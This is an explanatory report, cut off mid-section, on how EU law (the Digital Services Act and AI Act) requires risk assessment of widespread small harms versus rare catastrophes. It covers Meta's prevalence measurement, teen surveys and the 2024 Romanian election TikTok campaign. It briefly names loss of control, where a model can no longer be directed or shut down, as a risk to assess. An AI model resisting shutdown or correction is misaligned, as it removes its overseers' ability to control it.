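# Widespread small harms and rare catastrophes in regulatory risk assessment

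## The two kinds of harm and the laws that require them to be assessed

Regulatory risk assessment means identifying the harms a product or service might cause, estimating their likelihood and severity, and deciding what to do about them. Two European Union laws require large technology companies to do this for harms to society at large. The Digital Services Act of 2022 (DSA) governs online platforms and search engines, and the AI Act of 2024 governs AI systems and the models they are built on. Both laws have covered OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT since the summer of 2026.

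On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the Digital Services Act's term for a search service with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the resulting duties, which include assessing risks to minors, users' wellbeing, elections and public security. Its duties as a maker of advanced AI models began in August 2025. OpenAI must therefore assess both harms that spread through a service with a huge audience, such as disinformation or damage to children's mental health, and dangerous abilities of the model itself, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon.

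It is not yet settled how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI reported about 159 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, but Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that these are only some of the chatbot's users, since it does not always search the web before answering. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, suggests that a request to name the candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not. The DSA extends the assessment to a service's "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for counting the chat function as one. The European Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and expects to investigate the functionalities behind it "and, where applicable, any related system",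 which leaves that argument open.

### Small harms in great numbers, and single disasters

Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Probability is the chance that the harm occurs over a stated period, usually a year. Severity is how bad the harm would be, whether measured in deaths, injuries, money or lost rights. The DSA does not define risk, but it also uses the terms probability and severity. Neither law gives a formula for combining them. The obvious method is to multiply the two for each possible outcome and add up the results, which gives the expected harm.

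A risk can have a large expected harm in two ways. Aggregate harm is the large total of very many events that are each minor or limited to one person. A rare catastrophe is a single, extremely severe event with a low or unknown yearly probability. Videos that push teenagers towards starving themselves cause aggregate harm. A pandemic that somebody starts with an AI model's help would be a rare catastrophe, and so would an AI system that its operators can no longer shut down.

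Aggregate harm happens every day, whereas a rare catastrophe may never happen. A platform with a hundred million users will show something harmful to a child tomorrow, but we don't know how many children will see it or how it will affect them.

That difference in frequency affects what evidence is available. A platform can sample what its users saw last month, count the harmful items, change its software and count again. It is harder to show that those items caused harm, because a child who saw a video and later came to harm might have come to harm anyway. Assessors cannot count attacks that have never happened, so they have to rely on tests of what the model can do, expert judgement and similar disasters, none of which directly gives a yearly probability.

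Society gets many chances to correct widespread small harms, but the injuries to individuals can be permanent. A company that discovers it has been recommending dangerous videos can stop, and harm will fall the following month, but this does not undo a lasting injury a child has already suffered. After a catastrophe, society itself may be unable to recover, and the company learns that its safeguards were too weak only from the event they were meant to prevent.

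The two kinds of harm also have different victims. Aggregate harm falls mainly on users of the service, one at a time, and often affects some groups more than others, such as the young or speakers of a language that few moderators read. Most victims of an engineered pandemic would never have used the model that helped to cause it.

Some harms have features of both kinds. A false story about an election does little harm each time someone reads it, but all the readings together might change who governs, a single outcome that is hard to undo.

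### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) never defines the "systemic risk" that its largest services must assess. Article 34, which Prighter's *Risk assessment* (2025) reproduces in full, has a list instead, with four groups of risk:

- the spread of illegal content through the service;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including privacy, free expression, media pluralism and the rights of the child;
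- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects in relation to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental wellbeing.

The provider must assess these at least once a year, and also before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. It must consider how its recommendation algorithms, content moderation, terms of use, advertising and data handling affect each risk, whether people are deliberately manipulating the service, and whether the risks differ between regions or languages. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* observes that the duty to assess before launch may weigh more heavily on an AI company than on an older platform, because models and features change quickly and there is little guidance.

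Article 34 also requires an assessment proportionate to the risks, "taking into consideration their severity and probability". Recital 79, part of the explanatory preamble to the DSA, suggests that an assessor might consider whether the harm could affect a large number of people, whether it might be irreversible, and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation. Aggregate harm usually affects many people, while catastrophes are more likely to be irreversible. The recital does not rank those two factors or explain how to assess a harm that scores high on one and low on the other, so the company doing the assessment must decide.

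Once the provider has identified its risks, Article 35 requires it to adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them, paying particular attention to the measures' effects on fundamental rights. The article lists eleven kinds of measure, such as redesigning an interface, changing an algorithm, verifying users' ages and labelling deepfakes. Nearly all of them suit harms that a company can increase or reduce by adjusting its service.

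The DSA can also apply to catastrophes. Article 34 covers "actual or foreseeable" effects, including those on public security and public health. On that wording, the provider of a search engine whose answers could guide someone through making a pathogen must assess that as a systemic risk, even if nobody has ever tried to use it that way. The Commission has not yet settled whether it will read the article that way for ChatGPT.

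### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act applies the same term, systemic risk, to models rather than services. Article 3(65), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* quotes in full, limits it to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. The impact can come from the model's reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

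Because of the word "or", the definition can cover both kinds of harm. A model that does a little harm to many people can pose a systemic risk through its reach, and a model that could help to kill many people in a single event can pose one through its foreseeable effects. The definition leaves out harm that has nothing to do with advanced capabilities, which is much of what the DSA covers. For example, a video that glorifies self-harm is just as harmful if a simple algorithm recommends it.

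Article 55 places four duties on the providers of these models:

- to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the Act;
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

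Recital 118 of the AI Act addresses models inside designated services. Because these services are already subject to the DSA's risk management, the recital creates a presumption that the provider has met the corresponding AI Act obligations, unless significant systemic risks outside the DSA emerge. In effect, the DSA assessment covers aggregate harms and the AI Act covers the rest. This division is only approximate, because a recital guides interpretation but creates no duties, and because OpenAI also sells access to its models to other businesses, whose products are outside ChatGPT's DSA assessment.

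*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, amended the EU's AI Act but did not change Article 3(2), Article 3(65) or Article 55. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help to decide who gets a job, to December 2027 and August 2028. The law firm Osborne Clarke has published the amended Act with the changes marked, in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

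Two of the changes do affect services like ChatGPT. The AI Office now has sole authority under the Act over AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large platform or search engine, and recital 32 of the amending regulation makes the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation and audit the "first point of entry" for examining them. The AI Office can still investigate and punish breaches of the AI Act afterwards. But under the same recital, officials may use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Information that a provider gives the AI Office about the dangers of its model may therefore not reach the officials judging its DSA assessment.

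The other change is a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It covers systems meant to produce such material, and systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce it and whose providers lack reasonable safeguards. The harm is aggregate, because each image injures one person and the systems produce many images. Legislators chose a ban, so the rule applies without any company first having to estimate the yearly number of victims.

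The Commission's powers over model providers are also new. For a year after the duties began, it could only talk to companies. Since 2 August 2026, according to its AI Act Service Desk, it can request information, obtain access to a model to test it, require measures against a risk, impose fines, and have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The fines run up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR, which adds that models released before 2 August 2025 have a transitional period. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over advanced AI. The Commission prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and reserves its formal powers for cases where these are not enough.

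### The four steps of the Code of Practice

Article 55 is short, and providers need more detailed guidance. Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* allows a provider to show compliance by "alternative adequate means". Signing does not prove compliance, because the July 2026 amendments confirm that codes of practice give no presumption of conformity with the law. Still, the Code is the fullest account of how a company should assess a catastrophe that has not happened. Its safety and security chapter centres on four steps.

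*Identify.* The provider draws up a list of risks that its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and decides which of them are systemic. How fast the harm would spread and how hard it would be to reverse both count in that decision. Whatever the result, every signatory must also assess four specified systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, where a model makes it easier to develop or use such weapons;
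- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, where a model enables large and sophisticated attacks on computer systems;
- harmful manipulation, where a model helps somebody to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

The provider then writes scenarios that describe how each risk could turn into harm.

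In the analysis step, the provider gathers evidence. Some of it is not specific to the model, such as published research and records of past incidents. Some comes from tests of the model, including tests of uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from using it. The provider also models the path from the system to the injury and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The Code allows these estimates to be expressed in numbers, categories or words, which gives companies a great deal of freedom. After release, the provider keeps collecting evidence from actual use.

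The provider decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing its estimate with criteria it wrote down beforehand. For the specified systemic risks, these criteria must include risk tiers, which are levels of capability or risk at which stated safeguards become necessary. The provider must also leave a safety margin for what it does not know. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must not go ahead as planned, and may have to delay or restrict the release or withdraw the model.

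Safeguards that mitigate risk include removing dangerous material from the training data, teaching the model to refuse certain requests, limiting who may use it and guarding its files against theft. A company that finds a risk unacceptable adds safeguards, estimates the risk again and decides again whether to accept it.

Three of the four specified risks are rare catastrophes in their worst form. The exception is harmful manipulation, which can work through millions of small influences. The DSA's list leans towards harms that happen daily. Each law therefore requires companies to assess a fixed list of harms, but leaves them to identify most harms of the other kind.

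### Who does the work and who checks it

Under both laws, the company assesses itself. This is hard to avoid because only the company has the data and the model, but it means the party with the most to lose from a bad rating writes the first draft of it.

The DSA subjects that draft to outside scrutiny. Independent auditors must examine each designated service every year, at the provider's expense, and the provider must publish its risk assessment and the audit report. Researchers vetted by the authorities can request internal data to study systemic risks. The Commission supervises ChatGPT together with Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators and the Commission, also publishes a yearly survey of the field, most recently *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide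 turnover. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, puts total fines so far at about €870 million, the largest being €550 million against the shopping site AliExpress.

Fewer people see the assessment of a model. Signatories of the Code send the AI Office a report on each model when they release it, and in most cases they must bring in independent evaluators for the specified systemic risks. The AI Act itself requires no yearly audit of model providers. Under the Code, signatories publish a summary only so far as this is needed to assess or reduce the risk. The secrecy has a decent reason, since a detailed account of how a model failed a test on biological weapons might help someone who wants to make them. But it also means that hardly anybody outside the company and the AI Office can check an estimate of the chance of an attack, whereas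 outsiders can check an estimate of harm to teenagers against data.

### An invented provider with two equal risks

This comparison uses an invented company that runs a large online service on top of its own advanced AI model, and so falls under both laws. The company has two risks. All the figures are also invented and are not estimates of any real company's risks.

| Invented figures | Content harm | Attack risk |
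| --- | --- | --- |
| Event | A minor views harmful content | The model enables a mass-casualty attack |
| Frequency | 100 million views a year | 1 chance in 10,000 each year |
| Severity | 1 view in 100,000 leads to a serious injury, counted as a hundredth of a death | 100,000 deaths |
| Expected harm per year | 10 death-equivalents | 10 deaths |

The content harm comes to 100,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 1,000 serious injuries a year, or 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 death-equivalents. The attack risk comes to 100,000 ÷ 10,000 = 10 expected deaths a year. The figures were chosen to make the two equal, but the equality is fragile. Counting a serious injury as a tenth of a death would make the content harm ten times as large as the attack risk, and putting the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000 would do the reverse. Hospital records and surveys might help to settle the value of an injury, but an assessor could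 not use records of past attacks to determine whether 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000 is right.

Two harms with equal averages can also have very different histories. If nothing changed for a century, the example provider's service would injure about 1,000 young people a year, or about 100,000 in total. Over the same century there would be about a 1 percent chance of at least one attack, and each attack would kill 100,000 people. A regulator who judged the company by its record would almost certainly conclude that only the content harm was real.

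Suppose the company's assessors assess both risks with the same scoring table, the same test of whether a safeguard is worth its cost, and the same scale for the remaining risk. Since the expected harms are equal, any difference between the two ratings must come from something else. It might come from a considered judgement, for instance that 100,000 deaths at once are worse than the same number spread over many years, or that thin evidence calls for more caution. Or it might come from where somebody happened to draw the line between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". The treatment is coherent if the assessors can name the difference between the harms that justifies the different ratings, and would still defend it after seeing the arithmetic. Can the same scores, tests and ratings meet that standard for both kinds of harm?

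## Measuring harms that happen often

The estimate of the example provider's content harm depends on the number of harmful views, the rate of injury per view and the value given to each injury. The value is a judgement. The other two are factual claims, and the evidence is far better for the number of views than for the injury rate.

### Counting harmful views

A company cannot have people check every view of every post, so it estimates prevalence, the share of all content views that are views of harmful content. Analysts draw a random sample of views, reviewers label each one as harmful or harmless, and the analysts divide:

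prevalence = harmful views in the sample ÷ all views in the sample

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, samples views instead of posts because a post can only harm people who see it. A post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one. In *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook*, Meta compares this to testing the air for pollutants, where the concentration matters. The method also catches harmful posts that nobody reported and that the company's software missed, since reviewers look at all the sampled posts.

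Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. That is a large increase, but an assessor cannot tell from a count of posts or comments how many people read them.

Because reviewers label only a sample, the result has a margin of error. The usual 95 percent confidence interval, a range built to contain the true value 95 times out of 100, is

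p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the prevalence in the sample and n is the number of views labelled. If reviewers label 100,000 views and find 100 harmful ones, p is 0.1 percent, the margin is about 0.02 percentage points, and the range is 0.08 to 0.12 percent. The total number of views on the service does not appear in the formula, so 100,000 labels are as informative about 100 billion views as about 100 million. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

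The method works less well as the harm gets rarer. At a prevalence of 0.001 percent, a sample of 100,000 views contains one harmful view on average, and often none. An assessor who finds none can say with 95 percent confidence only that prevalence is below about 0.003 percent. On a service with 100 billion views a year, that still allows 3 million harmful ones. For this reason Meta gives only a ceiling for its rarest categories. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* puts terrorist propaganda at "at most" 0.05 percent of views on Facebook in the last quarter of 2021.

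The formula accounts only for sampling error, but reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly label one in 2,000 harmless views as harmful, a sample of 100,000 with 100 truly harmful views will gain about 50 false ones. The estimate then rises from 0.1 to 0.15 percent, well outside the interval. Meta has at least two people label each sampled view and a third settle disagreements, which should remove most careless mistakes but not errors caused by an ambiguous rule.

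Meta defines prevalence as the share of views that go to content breaking its own rules, so the figure depends on what those rules prohibit. In 2021, Rosen, then a Meta vice-president, put hate speech at about 5 views in every 10,000 in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* and called prevalence the most important measure. By the end of that year the figure was 2 to 3 in 10,000. Better detection may well explain the fall, and Rosen credits improved AI systems with much of the earlier fall. But a company that relaxed its definition of hate speech would also report a fall, while its users went on seeing the same posts. Ernst & Young audited the figures for late 2021 and found them fairly stated, but gave no opinion on Meta's policies or on how it labels content.

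### The average minor and the most exposed

The example provider, whose figures are all invented, has 5 million users who are minors, and each sees 20,000 items a year. That makes 100 billion views. At a prevalence of 0.1 percent, 100 million of those views are of harmful items, an average of 20 per minor.

Prevalence is 0.1 percent whether every minor sees 20 harmful videos or some see far more than others. Recommendation software shows people more of what they have lingered on, so a teenager who stops at one video about starvation diets may get many more. If half of the harmful views fall on 1 percent of the minors, those 50,000 see 1,000 each, nearly three a day, and the other 4.95 million see about 10 each.

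*Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025), a test of Instagram's protections for teenagers by the child-safety group Fairplay, describes the case of Molly Russell, a British girl who died in 2017 aged 14. She had seen more than 2,000 disturbing posts on Instagram in six months.

Concentration of views changes who gets hurt and may change how many. If every harmful view carries the same 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious injury, the total stays at 1,000 injuries a year however the views are distributed. Half of those injuries would occur in the heavily exposed group, whose members would each have a yearly risk of 1 in 100, against about 1 in 10,000 for everyone else. But the harm from repeated exposure may grow faster than the number of views. For example, if only minors who see more than 500 harmful items a year come to serious harm, all the injuries result from concentration, because the same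 views spread evenly would injure nobody.

An assessor therefore needs the distribution of harmful views across users as well as the average. The company can estimate it from the same logs by sampling minors instead of views and counting the harmful items each of them saw. This costs more, because reviewers or software must go through a long history for each person. The extra cost seems worth paying, at least for minors, because an average cannot show whether a problem is mild and widespread or severe and concentrated among 50,000 minors.

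### Asking users what happened to them

Companies can also ask people what they have experienced. Meta's best-known attempt is the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, or BEEF, a survey of Instagram users in the summer of 2021. Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director at Facebook, worked on it as a consultant and presented its findings to the US Senate two years later. Meta's slides describing the survey (Meta, 2024) became public as a court exhibit.

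The researchers chose 22 kinds of bad experience and asked each respondent about five of them, picked at random. The possible answers were "yes, during the last 7 days", "yes, but more than 7 days ago" and "no". The middle option comes from an older Meta survey, whose designers used it to reduce over-reporting, because people who can only answer yes or no about the past week tend to include older incidents. Anyone who had had any of the five experiences then answered further questions, such as where in the app it happened and how long the feelings lasted. Press accounts of the number of responses range from nearly 238,000 in Particle's *Meta Presses Key Witness Over Teen Harm Research* to 270,000 in Tsuji's (2025) *Meta’s highest executives neglected to help prevent sexual harassment of children*.

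In the past week, 51.6 percent of all respondents, and 54.1 percent of those aged 13 to 15, had had at least one of their five experiences. This headline figure is a poor measure of harm because the 22 experiences included seeing too many adverts, the app crashing, and feeling that too few people saw one's posts. The figures for single experiences are more useful.

One of those figures circulated in two versions. In October 2021 Bejar told Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that 24.4 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. Meta's researchers later revised this to 13 percent, according to *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (Bejar, 2023). Notes in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (Bejar, 2023) explain that the first figure was a share of those who had reported some bad experience, while the second is a share of everyone that age.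 Since 54.1 percent had reported a bad experience, 24.4 percent of that group is 13.2 percent of the whole. Fung's CNN report on the Senate hearing, *Execs ignored the damage Instagram does to teens, Meta whistleblower tells Congress*, still gave "more than 25%" rather than the corrected figure.

More results became public through the courts. Rozen, in *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude*, reported for Reuters that 19 percent of users aged 13 to 15 had seen unwanted nudity and about 8 percent had seen somebody harm themselves or threaten to. Meta's audited prevalence figures for Instagram come from the same year, so the two sets can be compared.

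| Instagram, 2021 | Share of views, all users, October to December (Meta) | Share of 13- to 15-year-olds reporting it in a survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nudity | 0.02 to 0.03 percent | 19 percent (Rozen) |
| Suicide and self-harm | at most 0.05 percent | 8 percent (Rozen) |
| Bullying | 0.05 to 0.06 percent | 11 percent, as the target (Tsuji) |
| Unwanted sexual advances | no figure | 13 percent (Bejar) |

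Meta replied that the two measure different things. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the nudity figure came from a survey of users about their experiences, not a review of posts. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in a deposition that self-report surveys are "notoriously problematic".

Stone is right about the difference, but much of the apparent contradiction comes from the units. Prevalence is the share of views that are harmful, while the survey measures the share of people who encounter harmful content in a week. Each minor on the example provider's service sees 385 items a week. At a prevalence of 0.05 percent, a teenager seeing that many items has a 1 − 0.9995³⁸⁵, or about 17 percent, chance of meeting at least one harmful item in a week. Meta's published ceiling is therefore compatible with 8 percent of young teenagers encountering self-harm content in a week.

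For nudity, the same calculation gives 7 to 11 percent, compared with the 19 percent who reported it. Several things could explain the gap. Teenagers may see more than 385 items a week, or more nudity than the average user. Mosseri said that most sexually explicit images are sent in private messages, where Meta has to weigh users' privacy. And the survey question covered images that people did not want to see, whether or not those images broke a rule.

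Bejar's criticism concerns that last point. When he ran Facebook's support tools before 2015, well over 90 percent of the problems users reported did not break company policy. In half of the cases that teenagers rated most intense, the content looked harmless to an outsider. He gives the example of a comment on his daughter's video about cars that told her to get back to the kitchen. Labelling views will miss most of these problems, as well as unwanted advances, 68.6 percent of which arrived in private messages, according to the survey slides.

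Counting user reports would miss most of these harms. Bejar wrote in an email to Zuckerberg that about 1 percent of people who had a bad experience reported it, and that 2 percent of those reports led to a removal. That is about two removals for every 10,000 people who had a bad experience.

Mosseri also has a point, because people forget and use words differently from researchers. Pew Research Center's *What Twitter users say versus what they do* (2023) compared American users' survey answers with their posts and found that some who said they had not tweeted about politics had done so in the past month, by Pew's definition. In the BEEF survey, a third of respondents dropped out before the question about age, so the figures for 13- to 15-year-olds come only from those who stayed to the end. Correcting for these flaws might change the 13 percent figure to 9 or 17 percent, but could hardly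 lower it to a level that a parent or regulator would ignore.

It is sensible to use both. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) found few specific metrics of any kind in the first round of risk assessments under the Act, and recommended adding user surveys. Meta no longer runs its BEEF survey, but it told CNN that it runs many other surveys of users' perceptions. In August 2026 it settled with the attorneys general of most US states for about $18 billion. According to Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), it committed to regularly evaluating how often teenagers have potentially harmful experiences. Bejar had asked for a stronger commitment, a quarterly public figure for the share of teenagers who received unwanted advances.

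### From a harmful view to an injury

Even a perfect count of views would not establish the example provider's rate of one serious injury per 100,000 harmful views. Counting the injured minors who saw harmful content would not establish it either, because the rate is a claim about causes. Depressed teenagers may look for bleak videos, and the software will then show them more, so injured teenagers will have seen more such videos than others even if the videos injured nobody.

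Experiments deal with this problem by assigning people at random. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, paid users to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 US election, and compared them with users who left for only one week. On an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, the six-week group improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. A standard deviation is the typical distance between one person and the average, so these are small changes. The participants were adults, and the study measured the combined effect of the apps' good and bad features.

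Evidence on children is mostly observational. In *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence*, Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed almost 12,000 American children for three years from the age of nine or ten. When a child's use rose above that child's own average, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, with small coefficients of 0.07 and 0.09, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. This order counts against the idea that unhappy children simply turn to their phones, but a third cause, such as a falling-out with friends, could still lead first to more scrolling and then to low mood. Such studies also tend to rely on people's own estimates of their use. Ernala, Burke and colleagues (2020) compared such estimates with Facebook's server logs and found that people overstated their time on the site and understated how often they visited.

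A small average effect can mean many additional cases in a large population. About 15 percent of Americans aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode in 2024. Suppose a service with 5 million minors worsened the mood of each by 0.05 standard deviations, roughly the size found in the experiment on adults. If symptoms follow a bell curve, the share above the threshold for an episode would rise from 15 percent to about 16.2 percent, or 60,000 more minors. Nobody has shown that the adult result carries over to minors in this way, and the shift would come from the whole service, not just its harmful items. Still, a company could cite the tiny effect and a critic the 60,000 cases, both based on the same study.

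Meta disputes the causal claim with national figures. The share of American teenagers who had a major depressive episode fell from about 21 percent in 2021 to 15 percent in 2024, and the share with serious suicidal thoughts fell from nearly 13 percent to 10 percent, while teenagers' social media use held steady or rose. These figures are a fair answer to anyone who blames social media for the whole rise in depression before 2021, but they are weak evidence that it does no harm. They start during the pandemic, when many other things were making teenagers unhappy, and a recovery from those could easily hide an effect of one percentage point.

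Meta's own research does not fill the gap. In its annotations on the leaked slides of its 2019 study of teenagers, Facebook wrote that the method was "not fit" to evaluate causal claims about social media and well-being, and Meta's *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021) adds that some of the work drew on only 40 teenagers. The BEEF survey was better designed to test causal claims because it included a holdout group of users who had not received the changes that Instagram's well-being teams made in the first half of 2021. Users with the changes reported fewer violent or disturbing images and more worries about data privacy. This is evidence that the changes affected users' experiences, but nobody followed the respondents to see who came to harm.

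Court cases have not established a rate of harm either. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found Meta liable for misleading consumers about the risks its platforms pose to children, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*. That verdict does not establish how large the risks are. The August settlement ended a federal trial in California, so that case will not produce a finding on causation.

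An experiment large enough to measure serious injuries would be hard to run. Suppose that 2 in every 1,000 minors would suffer such an injury in a year anyway, and that the example provider's harmful content adds 1,000 cases among its 5 million minors, raising the rate to 2.2 in 1,000. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 820,000 minors in each of two groups and medical records for all of them, and would have to keep harmful content away from one group for a whole year. Smaller, cheaper studies could link logs to questionnaires. Meta's *User Guide for the Instagram Data Access Pilot for Well-being Research* (2026) describes a pilot that gives outside researchers Instagram data for work on well-being. Such studies can measure mood much better than rare, severe injuries.

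Uncertainty about the injury rate affects the example provider's total much more than sampling error does. Sampling error puts its harmful views between 80 and 120 million a year, so with the injury rate held fixed, the harm is between 8 and 12 death-equivalents. If views are instead held at 100 million and the company's assessors cannot tell an injury rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in a million, as is realistic given the studies above, the harm could be anywhere between 1 and 100 death-equivalents. More labelling would narrow only the first range.

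For some decisions the second range hardly matters. If the provider changes its recommendation software and harmful views fall by half, injuries should also fall by about half, whatever the rate per view, provided the fall reaches the most exposed minors too. A regulator can therefore use view counts alone to judge whether the service is getting safer. But to decide whether content harm deserves more money than the attack risk, the provider needs the total in deaths or something equivalent, and that total depends on the injury rate per view.

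## Checking whether small harms add up to a crisis

Multiplying harmful views by an injury rate gives the right total only if the harm from each view does not depend on how many other views there are. This is roughly true for much of what platforms show people. If a teenager in Lyon and another in Kraków watch the same video about starvation diets, neither is harmed more because the other watched it. In such cases an assessor can multiply and add, which is how the example provider's invented total of 10 death-equivalents a year was calculated.

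Adding up small harms gives the wrong answer when their total triggers something else, such as a change of government. It also fails when harmful events cause more harmful events, or weaken whatever would have contained the next one.

### How few votes can change an election

Romania elects its president in two rounds, and the two leading candidates in the first go through to a run-off. Agerpres' *PresidentialElection2024/AEP announces vote count completed* (2024) gives the final count for the round of 24 November 2024:

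| Candidate | Votes | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Călin Georgescu, independent | 2,120,404 | 22.94 percent |
| Elena Lasconi, Save Romania Union | 1,772,503 | 19.18 percent |
| Marcel Ciolacu, Social Democratic Party | 1,769,761 | 19.15 percent |

Ciolacu, the prime minister and the favourite in most polls, missed the run-off by 2,742 votes. More than 9.46 million people voted, according to Romania Insider's *Romania presidential elections first round final results 2024*, so 1 voter in 1,000 is about 9,460 people, more than three times the gap. Far fewer would have been enough, because each voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the gap by two votes. If 1,372 of Lasconi's voters, or about 1 in 6,900 of everyone who voted, had chosen Ciolacu, he would have gone through instead of her.

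Georgescu's place was much safer. He would have fallen to third only if about 350,000 of his voters had abstained, or if about 234,000 had switched and split evenly between Lasconi and Ciolacu. So a tiny influence could have changed who came second, but pushing Georgescu out of the top two would have taken a large one.

Nobody knows the gap between the candidates before the votes are counted. Suppose that polls show two candidates level, but the difference between them is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 200,000 votes. A campaign that moves 9,460 voters from one to the other has about a 3.8 percent chance of changing who wins, and a campaign that moves twice as many has about a 7.5 percent chance. Before the count, the risk therefore grows in proportion to the number of voters moved, and an assessor can add it up after all, provided the harm counted for each voter includes a share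 of the chance of changing the result. It is a mistake to estimate the harm per false video from earlier elections that were not close, because that estimate will be zero.

### The campaign on TikTok

Georgescu was polling below 1 percent four weeks before the vote, and he declared a campaign budget of zero. VIGINUM's *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025), a report by the French agency that detects foreign digital interference, describes how he became visible. Through Telegram and Discord channels, supporters got ready-made videos, advice on editing them so that TikTok would treat them as original, and hashtags to post in comments under popular videos, including those of rival candidates. The mass of comments made TikTok's recommendation software treat Georgescu as a rising topic and show him to people who followed other subjects. One hashtag with his name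 drew 73.2 million views in a week.

More than 100 paid influencers, with over 8 million followers between them, also made videos urging people to vote and describing an ideal candidate without naming one. They typically earned about €78 per 20,000 followers. Other accounts then filled the comments with Georgescu's name. According to VIGINUM, the influencers did not realise what they were taking part in.

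None of these comments would have worried a reviewer labelling posts one at a time. Romanian intelligence reported that nearly 25,000 accounts had become highly active two weeks before the vote, and that 797 of them had existed since 2016 but done very little until 11 November. An assessor who judged those accounts by their record in October would have found almost no activity to assess.

On 2 December, Romania's Constitutional Court confirmed the first-round result. Two days later the president declassified the intelligence notes, and complaints reached the court the next day (Verfassungsblog, 2024). On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the court unanimously annulled the whole election (Constitutional Court of Romania, 2024). In *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President*, Dobrescu (2025) summarises the grounds as undeclared campaign money, election material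 without the required markings, and misuse of platform algorithms that distorted the voters' will. These grounds include no estimate of how many votes the campaign moved.

### Who was behind it, and whether it worked

The evidence that somebody organised the campaign is stronger than the evidence that a foreign state did. According to OSW's *Romania constitutional court annuls presidential election* (2024), an analysis from a Polish research centre, the intelligence notes suggested a "state actor" and pointed indirectly to Russia without naming it. VIGINUM, which is sometimes cited as confirmation, worked mainly from other people's material, including those same notes. Its own technical work linked an agency that had approached influencers by email to marketing companies in Poland and Ukraine, but it concluded that the sponsor was unknown.

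The main challenge came from the US House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), a staff report that treats the DSA as a censorship law and publishes extracts from TikTok's confidential answers to the Commission. On 7 December 2024 TikTok wrote that it had "not found, nor been presented with, any evidence" of a network of 25,000 accounts tied to Georgescu's campaign. TikTok had detected three coordinated operations around the election, none run from Russia. The only one that promoted Georgescu operated from Romania and had fewer than 2,000 followers. The committee also cites press reports that Romania's tax authority had traced the money for the supposed Russian campaign to the National Liberal Party, a domestic rival.

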